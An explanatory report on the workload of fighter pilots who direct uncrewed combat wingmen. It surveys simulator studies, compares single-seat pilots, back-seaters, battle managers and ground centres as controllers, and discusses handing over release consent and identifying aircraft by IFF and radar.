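*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers 19 studies that used a computer test in which people handle several flight-like tasks at once. Workload scores averaged 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones. But the easy versions scored as high as 56 in some studies and the hard ones as low as 45 in others, so we can't tell from a score of 50 alone whether the task was easy or hard.

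A workload rating also covers the whole task and is given from memory. A pilot could be overloaded for twenty seconds of a ten-minute fight and still rate the fight as moderately demanding. Those twenty seconds would matter more than the rest of the fight if the wingman requested consent to release a weapon during them.

Heart rate can show when workload rises, since a chest strap records it continuously. But it also responds to fear and physical strain, which fighter pilots often experience, so researchers often combine several measures. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating mental workload during multitasking in simulated flight*, gave 26 people different numbers of subtasks and recorded their heart activity, activity in the front of the brain, NASA-TLX ratings and task performance.

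Another way to measure workload is to add a second task and see whether performance drops. If pilots fly less accurately while using a tablet, the tablet is probably taking attention the pilots need for flying. Unlike a rating, this shows a practical consequence of workload. But people can often maintain their performance for a while by trying harder, so a pilot who is still flying well may have very little attention to spare.

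The VACP scale estimates workload without a pilot, so engineers can use it to compare cockpit designs before building them. Experts rate each task's visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (movement) demands, each up to a maximum of 7, and software adds up the ratings for everything the pilot would be doing at a given moment. A simple total can be misleading, because listening to two people at once is harder than listening to one while looking at a map, even if the ratings add up to the same amount.

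### The 2020 model of a pilot with three wingmen

Andrews and colleagues applied the VACP scale to the simulator fights in which nine former military pilots each commanded three wingmen against four enemy aircraft. They used recordings of these fights to build a computer model of the pilot's tasks. In the model, the pilot flies, fights, directs the wingmen and listens to the radio at the same time. The software draws the length and outcome of many of these tasks at random from distributions based on the recordings.

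The researchers ran 1,000 simulated fights with wingmen and 1,000 in which the fighter was alone. They calculated average workload from 30 runs of each.

| | With three wingmen | Fighter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 42.34 | 33.83 |
| Highest workload in the run they plotted | 61 | 47 |
| Average number of enemy aircraft surviving, out of four | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Fights in which all four enemy aircraft were lost | 18.4% | 0% |

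Directing the wingmen raised the average workload by 25 percent and greatly improved the result of the fight. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the extra work was probably worth it.

The researchers treated a workload total above 60 as more than any pilot could handle well. Their sources for this threshold include a 2003 Army project on vehicle electronics, so it is best used as a rule of thumb. Average workload was well below 60, but in the run they plotted, it exceeded 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in.

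The task ratings in Andrews's thesis help explain the first peak. Scanning the surroundings is rated 11.2, steering the fighter toward a target 22.6, and checking by eye and ear whether an attack has succeeded 17.2, for a total of 51. A radio call adds 9.6 and brings the total to 60.6, which matches the reported peak. Without wingmen, the pilot is scanning and attacking when the same call comes in, and the total is only 47. Listening to the call is equally hard in both cases, but the pilot with wingmen has less attention left for it.

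This result is worrying because radio calls are common in a fight and some affect the decision to shoot. An air battle manager might call to say that an aircraft the pilot took for hostile is friendly. Andrews and colleagues suggest that pilots could hand off some of their communications, but a pilot can't always know which calls are safe to miss.

#### Giving an order and watching what happens

The published paper gives workload totals of 6.6 to 7.3 for giving an order, 10.8 to 11.8 for planning, and 11.2 for deciding whether to override a wingman. Its totals for orders leave out the demand on hearing, which the thesis includes, so the gap between orders and the other two tasks may be smaller than these figures suggest.

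| Task | Hearing | Thinking | Seeing | Speaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for one wingman | – | 6.8 | 4.0 | – | 10.8 |
| Planning for three wingmen | – | 6.8 | 5.0 | – | 11.8 |
| Ordering an attack | 4.3 | 4.6 | – | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Giving a steering order | 4.3 | 5.3 | – | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Watching a wingman carry out an attack order | – | 6.8 | 4.0 | – | 10.8 |
| Deciding whether to override a wingman | – | 6.8 | 4.4 | – | 11.2 |

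When hearing is included, giving an order takes about as much effort as deciding on an override, but less of that effort is thinking. Planning, watching and deciding on an override each rate 6.8 out of 7 for thinking, while giving an order rates about 5. An interface that makes orders easier to give would therefore do little to ease the tasks that require the most thought.

Watching the wingman also takes longer than giving it orders, since a pilot can order an attack in seconds but the wingman needs well over a minute to carry it out. Most of the work of directing a wingman this way comes after the order.

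The level of command made little difference to the modeled workload, which averaged 43.2 when the pilot gave only steering orders and 42.2 when the pilot gave only attack orders. More capable software let the wingmen destroy more enemy aircraft but reduced the pilot's workload by only one point. This result depends on the experts' assumption that watching a wingman takes the same amount of thought regardless of the order. If pilots came to trust the software and watched less closely, their workload would fall, but they would also be less likely to notice a bad attack.

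Keeping the fighter out of the fight made a much bigger difference. When the pilot only directed the wingmen from a distance, average workload fell to 19.8, compared with 33.8 for a pilot fighting alone. But more enemy aircraft survived, about 1.9 compared with 1.58 when the pilot fought too. Andrews recommends this arrangement, partly because it keeps the pilot farther from enemy fire. However, Andrews modeled it by removing all of the pilot's own combat tasks, including responding to missile warnings. This assumes that the enemy doesn't attack the pilot, which a real enemy might do.

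#### What the model leaves out

Comparing a lone fighter with a fighter and three wingmen strongly favors the wingmen. A formation lead normally has at least one human wingman, and a commander would avoid sending one fighter against four. A better comparison would be with a pilot leading three human wingmen. We can't tell from the model whether collaborative combat aircraft would give that pilot more work or less.

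Nobody flew the simulator without wingmen. In the recorded fights, the enemy aircraft was destroyed in 55 percent of encounters with a wingman and 11 percent of encounters with the pilot's own fighter. The model uses the 11 percent rate for a fighter that has no wingmen. But some pilots may have held back because they had wingmen to send ahead, and they might have fought differently alone.

The workload figures are also less certain than the results of the fights. Andrews found that the model matched the recordings fairly well on how many aircraft survived and how long the fights lasted. The pilots also filled in NASA-TLX questionnaires, but every fight included wingmen, so Andrews had no ratings from fights without them to compare with the model. The 25 percent increase is calculated from experts' ratings, and no pilot has confirmed it.

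Andrews and colleagues left out some of the scanning pilots do to monitor their instruments and the airspace, and the physical strain of hard maneuvers. They acknowledge that including these would probably have raised the workload. The simulated pilot also gave orders by voice. With a tablet, which most of the US flight tests have used, radio calls might interfere less with giving orders, but the pilot would have more to look at.

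### Flying formation while directing drones

McMullen and Grass (2013) measured how supervising UAVs affected pilots' flying in *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*. They recruited 34 military fighter aviators, all but one from the US Navy, to fly F/A-18 simulators. They did the work at the Naval Postgraduate School, more than a decade before the FQ-42 and FQ-44 first flew.

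Each pilot had to stay about 80 feet, cockpit to cockpit, from a computer-controlled lead aircraft. The lead flew the same five-minute mission every time, with three turns. After a practice flight, the pilots flew the mission once with nothing else to do. They then flew it twice more, in random order, with a second task each time.

The pilots already knew one of the two tasks. They received the coordinates of a tank by radio, entered them in the aircraft's computer and found the tank with an infrared targeting pod. For the other task, they directed several drones from a tablet mounted at the left side of the cockpit. They sent two reconnaissance drones to look at four sites, studied the pictures to find the site with missile launchers, and then sent armed drones to destroy the launchers. The enemy always shot down the first two armed drones, so the pilots had to try again.

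| | Flying only | Targeting pod | Directing drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lead | 166 feet | 238 feet | 281 feet |
| Distance for the middle pilot | 152 feet | 226 feet | 227 feet |
| Average variation (standard deviation) | 75 feet | 100 feet | 129 feet |

McMullen and Grass concluded that directing drones was significantly harder than using the pod. The averages support this conclusion, but the middle row, calculated from the results they list for each pilot, shows that the middle pilot flew almost exactly as far from the lead with the tablet as with the pod. Of the 33 pilots in the analysis, 20 were farther away with the tablet, 12 were closer, and one was the same distance away.

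Much of the difference in average distance comes from three pilots who averaged more than 650 feet from the lead while directing drones. Without them, the gap between the two tasks shrinks from 43 feet to 14. McMullen and Grass also analyzed their two types of simulator separately, and with one type the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

For safety, though, the three pilots may be the most important result. If a new task hardly affects most pilots but makes one in eleven fall far behind, an average increase of 43 feet describes the risk poorly. McMullen and Grass left out the 34th pilot, who averaged about 700 feet during the second tasks, because they judged that the pilot had not followed the instruction to stay close. They may be right, but the data would look the same if the pilot had been too busy to stay close.

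The pilots rated the workload of the pod and tablet tasks about equally, although McMullen and Grass measured a difference between them. Heart-rate recordings might have helped settle the matter, but the chest straps worked poorly over clothing and the data were unusable. Given this mismatch between ratings and measurements, pilots may be poor judges of how much a new task affects their flying, which is a reason for caution when officials report that pilots have grown comfortable with an interface.

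The pilots had between 400 and 3,200 flying hours, and McMullen and Grass found no evidence that the more experienced ones coped significantly better with the drones.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the tablet. The pilots had trained for years with targeting pods, while their drone training consisted of a short presentation and a practice scenario. More practice would probably have narrowed the gap. Flying in close formation while using a tablet is also unusually demanding, and pilots in a beyond-visual-range fight would normally fly much farther apart. On the other hand, the pilots' job with the simulated drones was easier in one respect, because the missile launchers couldn't maneuver.

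About three-quarters of the pilots destroyed all the launchers. McMullen and Grass scored this part only as a success or a failure, so the results don't show how carefully pilots studied the pictures before deciding that a site was a threat. Studying the pictures to make that decision is the part of the task most like judging a wingman's missile shot. Scielzo and Lin collected newer workload ratings in their 2025 F-16 simulator study, which was mainly about trust.

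### How many wingmen one pilot can direct

Proposals have ranged from three to eight wingmen per fighter, according to Trevithick. The Air Force based its 2023 plan on two. In January 2025, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, who led the design of the Air Force's future force, said tests and simulations had shown one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that he also said this could be done with less sophisticated autonomy. The exact number is classified, so outsiders can't check it against any measurement of workload.

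In 2022, Raytheon's engineers told TWZ that one pilot had been "essentially controlling" four drones in a program for a customer they wouldn't name. Like Kunkel's statement, this shows that a pilot can send orders to several aircraft, but not how well the pilot could follow what each one was doing.

Andrews's pilots, with three wingmen, gave an order every 35 seconds. At the same rate per wingman, a pilot with eight would give one about every 13 seconds. Nobody could fight that way for long, so the pilot would have to command the wingmen in groups. Grouping reduces the number of orders, since one order can send four wingmen to attack, but it doesn't reduce the number of approvals if each missile needs its own release consent.

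The 2020 model can't show whether eight is too many, because Andrews and colleagues ran it only with three wingmen and its experts assumed that planning for three is only one point harder than planning for one. Andrews describes a 2011 study by Schneider and McGrogan that used the same software to model crews operating MQ-1 Predators from the ground. Workload was low with one or two aircraft in quiet conditions, but unmanageable with three or more when the situation was changing quickly. Collaborative combat aircraft should need less attention than Predators, but the Predator crews didn't also have to fly a fighter.

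*GURU* (2026) describes field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised a far larger group, 100 robots of different kinds, and their measured workload repeatedly passed an overload threshold. A supervisor can tolerate overload for a while if the robots carry on safely, but an overloaded fighter pilot may miss an incoming missile.

Lt. Gen. Cropsey's December 2026 remark about a "massive cognitive load" referred to military operators in general, but he then applied it to CCAs. He told a conference on military simulation, "We risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected." He said pilots would need to face "a relatively simple set of decisions" to fight at the scale and speed the Air Force wants. He compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

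Developers can reasonably reply that a wingman doesn't have to send everything its sensors detect, and that good software could show the pilot only what calls for a decision. TWZ reported in 2022 that Lockheed Martin wanted the drones to work largely in the background and consult the pilot only on certain tactical questions. The pilots who came to want less detail about their wingmen did so largely through practice in simulation, and Cantwell reports that it reduced their overall burden. BAE Systems has also designed a new helmet display to turn fighter pilots into "one-person command centers," according to *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026).

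Filtering should help with routine information, such as the fuel state of a wingman that has plenty. Evidence about a target is harder to filter. If the software hides a weak or conflicting sensor reading because the target is probably hostile, the pilot can decide more easily but loses a reason to hesitate.

Better autonomy doesn't always reduce the pilot's workload. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a research review, cites evidence that operators' workload rises when automation replans frequently. A wingman that keeps switching to better plans may fight well, but its pilot has to keep working out what it is doing. Designers could limit how often the wingman changes its plan, though it might then miss some opportunities, or have it report only important changes, which could leave the pilot with an outdated picture.

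Cropsey wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulation before risking lives. A good simulator test would have the same pilots lead human wingmen in one fight and two, four or eight uncrewed ones in others, with radio calls arriving as they would in combat. Researchers could pause the fight when a wingman requests permission to fire and ask the pilot what the target is and how it was identified.

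## Who should direct the wingmen: pilot, back-seater or battle manager

If directing wingmen takes more attention than a fighter pilot can spare, the Air Force could give the job to a second crew member in a two-seat fighter, an air battle manager aboard a radar aircraft, or a controller at a ground command center.

The U.S. Air Force intends to have more than one kind of controller direct the wingmen. In its 2026 slide presentation, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, maintenance crews launch the wingmen, command centers track them around the world, and more than one type of aircraft can give them tactical orders. The wingmen are "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown." Several people may therefore direct the same wingman during a flight, but one of them has to hold release consent when it sends a request to fire.

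### The four positions compared

Most entries in this table are judgments, because nobody has published a test that ran the same fight with the controller in each position.

| | Single-seat pilot | Second crew member | Battle manager in a radar aircraft | Ground command center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare attention | Least, especially under attack | More, but also runs the fighter's sensors and weapons | More, but also directs other aircraft | Most, if it has enough staff |
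| View of the fight | Close, but narrow | The same as the pilot's, with more time to study it | Wide | Widest, but entirely dependent on links |
| Distance and link exposure | Short link | Short link, or longer if the fighter isn't stealthy | Long link | Very long link, probably through satellites |
| Survivability | Stealthy in an F-22, but close to the enemy | Less stealthy in an F-15 | A large aircraft that is easy to detect | Far away, but an enemy may know where it is |
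| Extra people | None | One per two-seat fighter | One for every few wingmen | One for every few wingmen, in shifts |
| Who answers for a shot | The pilot | Whichever crew member gave consent | The battle manager, perhaps relying on another crew's track | The controller or the commander on duty |

Distance matters mainly because of the radio. A signal spreads out as it travels, so with the same equipment it arrives 100 times weaker over 400 kilometers than over 40, and an enemy needs less power to jam it. The curve of the Earth also sets a limit. For antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in meters, the longest direct path in kilometers is about

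4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂).

Two aircraft at 10,000 meters can communicate by direct radio up to about 820 kilometers apart, but a ground antenna 10 meters high can reach a wingman at that altitude only up to about 420 kilometers away. A controller farther away needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay orders, which gives the enemy another target.

### Why the Air Force is starting with the F-22

In a report to Congress, the Air Force called the F-22 the "threshold platform" for CCAs, the only fighter it had decided to pair with them. It was still considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX, according to AIAA's *USAF Considering Expanding CCA Pairing Capabilities Beyond F-22* (2025).

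Sandboxx, a military news site, thought the F-22 was a sensible choice. The fighter was starting an $11 billion upgrade program, which made it convenient to add new hardware, and both the F-22 and the first CCAs specialize in air-to-air combat. The equipment is also cheap. TWZ calculated from the 2026 budget request that a tablet and its cables would cost about $86,000 per fighter. Col. Helfrich said in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), a transcript of a conference panel, that by February 2026 an F-22 pilot had directed a surrogate with the exact equipment the Air Force plans to field. The F-22 is also stealthier than the F-15, so it can probably stay closer to its wingmen without being seen.

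These are good reasons for choosing the airplane, but they have little to do with whether its pilot has time to direct wingmen. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, says simple interfaces let pilots of single-seat aircraft command drones. But Lt. Col. Jensen, whose unit experiments with the CCAs, told the panel that the burden of managing other aircraft in the formation was "quite high," though he expects it to fall as the autonomy improves. If he is right, the first F-22 pilots to take wingmen into combat will have the hardest job, because their wingmen will have the least mature software.

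### The case for a second seat

A pilot turning hard to escape a missile may go fifteen seconds without looking at a wingman's request to fire. In a two-seat fighter, the second crew member could read it. In the F-15E, that person is the weapon systems officer, who already uses four screens and two hand controls to monitor threats and select targets. Air Combat Command's *F-15E STRIKE EAGLE* says a crew of two can manage more demanding simultaneous tasks than a pilot alone.

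The newer F-15EX also has a fully equipped rear cockpit, but the US Air Force planned to fly with it empty. Maj. Joshua Campbell, an F-15E weapon systems officer with 1,500 hours in the jet, argues against this in TWZ's *USAF Should Look At China’s Future Multi-Crew Fighter Model For F-15EX*. Campbell wants the officer in the back to direct wingmen, pass intelligence to other aircraft and coordinate their attacks.

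Boeing, which builds the F-15EX, also likes the idea. Boeing test pilot Matt Giese said in Defense One's *Boeing might put a drone operator in the F-15EX’s back seat* (2024) that one pilot can fly the jet "really easily," but he thought there was probably a role for the back seat as missions with drones became more complicated. Boeing now advertises the jet as an "airborne director" for CCAs. Neither Campbell nor Boeing is neutral, since the idea would enlarge Campbell's own profession and Boeing would like to sell more fighters.

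China's air force seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It has a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and a Chinese state-owned newspaper in Hong Kong reported in 2024 that the back-seater in the J-16 was becoming an "air mission commanding officer" who would direct drones and other aircraft. Campbell warns that this may describe China's hopes more than its crews' current abilities.

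Campbell also cites a study from about 2021 by Wang Danjing and Liu Ying of China's Air Force Command College. They recommended pairing a two-seater, which controls the drones, with a single-seater, which stands guard and attacks. They argued that performance doesn't change in proportion to workload, so adding drones to a pilot's tasks could harm performance disproportionately. The mixed pair needs only one back-seater for two fighters, but that officer has four drones to direct if each fighter brings two.

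The F/A-18F Super Hornet, which the US Navy and Australia fly, also has a second seat. A Super Hornet tracked the target for the MQ-28's missile shot in Australia, while an operator aboard an E-7A gave permission to fire. If the Super Hornet's back-seater had given that permission instead, the same crew could have identified the target and approved the shot without a link to the E-7A, but they would have lost a possible second opinion.

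A back-seater feels the same g-forces as the pilot, often with less warning, and has to read a screen while feeling them. The Air Force would also have to train more officers and put more of them at risk. And two-seaters can't help an F-22 or F-35 pilot when none are nearby.

Even so, a back-seater looks like the best person to judge whether a wingman should shoot in a fast air battle. They have a short link to the wingman, don't have to fly, and can hear the pilot say "don't shoot" over the intercom even if the enemy is jamming every radio. The Air Force could test this fairly easily by having the same F-15E crews direct wingmen from the front seat in some simulated fights and from the back seat in others.

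### What a battle manager can see

In the Mitchell Institute's 2026 podcast *Command and Control Air Battle Management*, Lt. Col. Alex Wallis, who commands a battle management squadron, says that pilots become experts in their own aircraft, while battle managers spend their careers learning how all the aircraft should work together. He compares a battle manager to a football team's offensive coordinator, who calls the plays for the quarterback. The Air Force calls the pilot the quarterback, so the comparison suggests that the battle manager would choose where the wingmen are needed and the pilot would direct them once they arrive.

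Trained staff on the ground were directing fighters as early as the Battle of Britain. They followed German bombers on large maps and told squadrons when to take off and where to go. In the Cold War, controllers in the US air defense system SAGE could steer some fighters, such as the F-106, over a radio link, according to Doug Birkey of the Mitchell Institute. Unlike CCAs, those fighters still had a pilot aboard.

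A battle manager can follow far more airspace than a fighter's crew, as the Mitchell Institute's *Reclaiming Air Superiority* (2025) points out. This could improve decisions about whether to shoot as well as where to send aircraft. For example, a battle manager who has watched an aircraft since it left an enemy base knows where it came from, an important fact that a pilot who detected it two minutes ago doesn't have.

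#### The Lockheed Martin and University of Iowa flights

In November 2024, Lockheed Martin and the university's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) announced the flights over Iowa in which a battle manager aboard an L-39 trainer sent two AI-controlled L-29s against two mock enemies. According to Lockheed Martin's press release, the team had flown two earlier tests of this type, but these were the first in which a person oversaw the software in real time.

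Aviation Today's *Skunk Works Partnership Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management With AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) reports that the AI-controlled jets carried human pilots for safety and that the mock enemies were also L-29s. According to TWZ, jets with room for a pilot are convenient for this kind of test because US rules severely restrict flights with no one aboard.

The flights showed that one person in the air could assign two targets and let software manage the attack. Lockheed Martin didn't report how many orders the battle manager gave or whether each simulated shot needed approval. All four jets were the same type, so the software didn't have to deal with an enemy that could fly faster or turn more tightly.

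The battle manager in this test sat in the back seat of a small jet, without the usual large radar or colleagues. The test is therefore at least as relevant to a fighter's back-seater as to a battle manager aboard a radar aircraft. Australia's trials, with an operator aboard an E-7A, are better evidence about radar aircraft.

#### Too few radar aircraft

The US Air Force had 16 E-3 radar aircraft left in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With E-3s Busy Over Iran, New Report Calls E-7 ‘Indispensible’*. They averaged about 45 years old, and 56 percent of them could fly missions, according to the most recent figure. That left about nine aircraft for the whole world, and six E-3s were already deployed in the Middle East. The Pentagon tried to cancel their replacement, the E-7, in 2025, but Congress funded it.

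The E-3s also spent most of the past few decades over places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where no enemy aircraft threatened them. Against China, a large aircraft with a powerful radar would be an obvious target and would probably have to stay well back. Losing it could leave dozens of wingmen without a controller, whereas losing a fighter would affect only a few.

### The CSIS case for matching control to the mission

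A ground command center can have as many controllers as the Air Force is willing to train, and they don't have to evade missiles while they work. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers when these advantages outweigh the drawbacks of controlling the aircraft from a distance. CSIS is a research organization in Washington, and three of the analysis's four authors were military officers on fellowships there.

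They describe a trade-off between tactical responsiveness and operational effectiveness. Responsiveness is the ability to adjust quickly when something unexpected happens in a fight. By effectiveness, they mean concentrating forces on what matters most to the whole campaign, which a command center can judge better than a pilot who sees one part of it. They then imagine a war against an equally capable enemy and ask which matters more in each kind of mission.

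| Mission | Who should direct the wingmen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defenses | The pilot leading the formation | The enemy's actions keep changing the situation |
| Defending against aircraft and missiles | An air defense commander, on the ground or in a radar aircraft | The wingmen have to work with ships and missile batteries over a large area |
| Attacking supply lines | A command center | Planners choose the targets in advance and coordinate several kinds of weapon |
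| Searching an area for ground targets | The pilot | Nobody knows beforehand where the targets will be |
| Supporting troops in battle | A controller on the ground with the troops | That person can see what the troops need |

In one of their examples, two F-35s, each with four wingmen, are hunting enemy fighters when the lead pilot learns there are more opponents than expected. The pilot orders the wingmen to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back to regroup. A distant command center would probably take longer to recognize the problem and respond. In an attack on supply lines, however, the center could assign wingmen to protect a salvo of cruise missiles from enemy fighters without taking pilots away from other work.

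This is a convincing argument against putting control in the same place for every mission. But the authors give the pilot control of the wingmen in the fights that leave the least time to direct them. They do warn that wingmen with too little initiative could give pilots more information than anyone can process, and they propose preparing missions beforehand that the pilot can assign quickly. This would help with an order like "jam those fighters," but it wouldn't help the pilot determine whether a particular aircraft is hostile.

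The analysis also barely covers release consent. It describes people as staying "in the loop" by encoding the rules of engagement, which is different from approving a particular shot. A pilot who is well placed to direct the wingmen's movements may not be the right person to approve their missile shots, so the Air Force might do better to assign the two jobs separately.

CSIS argues from scenarios and did not measure how well anyone performed. In one scenario, a single fighter works with 10 wingmen, far more than any pilot has directed in published flight tests. CSIS also assumes that both sides can still use space and cyber systems to support their forces. Losing satellites would weaken the case for ground control much more than the case for cockpit control. CSIS recommends war games, and trials of cockpit interfaces in large exercises that reproduce the stress of these missions.

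### The Experimental Operations Unit and Exercise Emerald Flag

The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base runs most of the Air Force's experiments with these arrangements. It began with two people: Jensen, who had flown MQ-9 drones, and an F-35 pilot. The Air Force expanded it into a squadron-sized unit in June 2025. Jensen told the February 2026 panel that the unit's job is to "discover" how best to use CCAs while engineers are still developing them.

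At that point, the unit had little more than what Jensen called "whiteboard ideas." He said its members were treating the autonomy like a student pilot, who has to learn to stay in the assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before trying anything harder. He also pointed out that in a formation of 150 aircraft, every crew, not only the person in control, has to trust that the uncrewed ones will stay where they belong.

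The unit was to receive its own CCAs in the summer of 2026. Gen. Dale White preferred to call this stage "operator orientation" rather than flight test, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The unit worked with an MQ-28 during the Valiant Shield exercise that summer. The Aviationist describes a trial of servicing the drone at a forward arming and refueling point, a temporary site close to the fighting. Such sites matter for control because a wingman that takes off from one may be hundreds of kilometers from the pilot who will direct it. In October, the unit took part in the first flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A.

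The unit is also working out who should fill these jobs. Cantwell reports that Jensen has described "autonomous fighter squadrons" and is considering which existing specialists could staff them and which jobs would need new training.

Emerald Flag, run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, is the first large exercise for the US CCAs. In early December 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base, near Eglin, to take part, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). As of December 5, the Air Force had not released any results.

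Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer fighters in a small offensive mission against enemy aircraft. It would be their first live attempt at a complete attack sequence. Bartlett wanted to learn whether the radio worked and whether "the button I push to say 'target'" worked properly. A large exercise is a good place to ask these basic questions, even though the aircraft are already in production, because a button that works in a quiet test may not work when dozens of aircraft are sharing the network. Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command, so it would also be a good place to practice passing a wingman from one controller to another.

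### Handing over a wingman in mid-mission

A wingman may need a new controller because the pilot directing it is low on fuel, under attack or too far away. Campbell suggests that an F-15EX crew could collect wingmen from rear bases and pass them to fighters nearer the enemy. Trevithick reports that the US military services eventually want to exchange control of their wingmen with one another.

The command center may also need the wingmen elsewhere. In another CSIS example, F-35s and their wingmen are hunting enemy fighters when a command post learns that an enemy squadron is about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command post takes the wingmen to defend it, and the F-35s continue without them at greater risk. This could be the right decision for the campaign, but the F-35 pilots would need to know immediately that they no longer had the wingmen.

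The Air Force does not appear to have published its procedure for a handover. A careful one might work like this:

1. The current controller offers the wingman to a particular person.
2. That person checks the link and reviews the wingman's fuel, weapons, task and targets.
3. The new controller accepts.
4. The wingman's software starts taking orders from the new controller and reports the change to both people.

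Pilots of aircraft with two sets of flight controls already do something similar. One says aloud who has the airplane and waits for the other to confirm it. But they sit in the same cockpit, so each can see whether the other is holding the stick.

#### When each person thinks the other has consent

Suppose an F-22 pilot who is low on fuel offers control of a wingman to a battle manager. The pilot sees that the offer was sent and heads home, assuming the battle manager now holds release consent. The battle manager hasn't noticed the offer among a dozen other messages and assumes the pilot still holds consent. Then the wingman requests permission to fire. Under an approval rule, both people may see the request and leave it to the other, so the wingman misses its chance to fire. Under a veto rule, the wingman fires while each person assumes the other is checking the target.

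Confirmations reduce the problem but can't eliminate it. The battle manager can confirm the handover but won't know whether the confirmation arrived unless the pilot replies, and then the pilot won't know whether the reply arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain. If each message has a 90 percent chance of arriving, the handover, confirmation and reply all get through 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Sending each message twice raises this to 97 percent (0.99³), but only if one loss doesn't make another more likely, and a jammer may well block both copies.

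It would be safer to rely on the wingman's own record of who is in charge. Its software would accept consent to fire from only one person at a time, and both screens would show who that was. If a screen received no update from the wingman for a few seconds, it would show "unknown" instead of an old name. Some shots would be lost while people sorted out who was in charge, but nobody would assume from an outdated screen that someone else was checking the target.

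The Air Force would also need a rule about approvals given before the handover. If the pilot approved an attack a minute earlier, the new controller may not have looked at the target. Canceling the approval would let the new controller decide, but it could stop a wingman just as it was about to fire at an aircraft threatening the formation. One compromise would be to forbid handovers while a wingman is attacking, unless its current controller can no longer direct it.

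A wingman could accept an order to hold fire from anyone in the formation, even someone without release consent, so that a nearby crew that noticed a mistake could stop the shot directly. But a confused crew, or an enemy who had broken into the network, could then stop the wingmen from shooting in the middle of a fight.

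## Identifying an aircraft before shooting at it

Someone has to identify the target before anyone can sensibly approve a wingman's shot. Combat identification means deciding whether a detected aircraft is hostile, friendly or neutral with enough confidence to act. A mistake may kill an ally, but taking too long to decide may let an enemy shoot first. Crews have several ways to identify an aircraft from far away, and all of them can give misleading results.

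### Finding an aircraft and asking who it is

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. A pulse that lasts a millionth of a second is about 300 meters long, many times the length of a fighter, so an ordinary radar detects an aircraft as a blob with a direction and a distance. Software links successive echoes into a track, which also gives the aircraft's course and speed. The track can break if the aircraft flies behind a mountain or so close to another aircraft that the radar can't separate them. When two blobs reappear, the software may attach the old identity to the wrong one.

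The fighter's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment can then transmit a coded question, and a transponder aboard the other aircraft automatically sends a coded reply identifying it. US forces now use a secure version called Mode 5. RTX, which makes IFF equipment, says the Pentagon stopped issuing keys for the previous version, Mode 4, in June 2020.

Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) identifies only friends. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for testing weapons, describes Mode 5 as a way to identify friendly aircraft that carry a transponder, and says other techniques are needed to identify enemies and neutrals. A friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken or switched off, its crew loaded the wrong code, or its own wing is blocking the antenna. An airliner can't send a Mode 5 reply because it has no military codes.

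If 100 aircraft are in the air, 95 of them friendly, and one friendly transponder in 20 doesn't answer, about five friends and five enemies will be silent. A pilot who fired at every silent aircraft would be shooting at friends about half the time. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, made a similar argument in 1993 in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. It said that when the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and its failure to reply probably won't justify firing. A former Air Force fighter pilot interviewed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that a silent aircraft must also show hostile intent before a pilot fires, and that "if they're just flying, that's not hostile intent."

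### Recognizing an aircraft that does not answer

Some techniques need no cooperation from the target. The simplest is to listen for its radar. Each type of radar has characteristic frequencies, pulse shapes and pulse repetition rates, so a receiver can often identify which type an aircraft is carrying. This works only if the aircraft is transmitting, and a careful enemy may keep its radar off.

A fighter's radar can also recognize an engine. Radio waves enter the target's air intakes and bounce off the spinning blades, whose motion slightly shifts the frequency of the echo. This works only from certain angles, and knowing the engine isn't enough to identify the airplane. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine, while F-16s don't all have the same one.

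High-resolution radar, which engineers were still developing in 1993, uses much shorter pulses. A pulse lasting five billionths of a second is 1.5 meters long, so the nose, wings and tail can return separate echoes. Software compares the pattern of echoes with a catalog of known aircraft. The catalog has to include patterns from every angle for every aircraft that might be hostile, because the pattern from the side is very different from the one from the front. An enemy who learned which features the software relied on could try to disguise them, so the method has to stay secret, even from some allies.

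Even if a pilot recognizes an aircraft's type perfectly, that may not show which side it is on. Kuwait and the US Navy both fly F/A-18s, and opposing sides in the 1991 Gulf War used some of the same equipment. The aircraft's origin can help if a battle manager has tracked it since it left an enemy base, but a break in the track removes most of that certainty.

Behavior is weaker evidence. An aircraft flying fast toward a ship could be attacking it or coming home to land.

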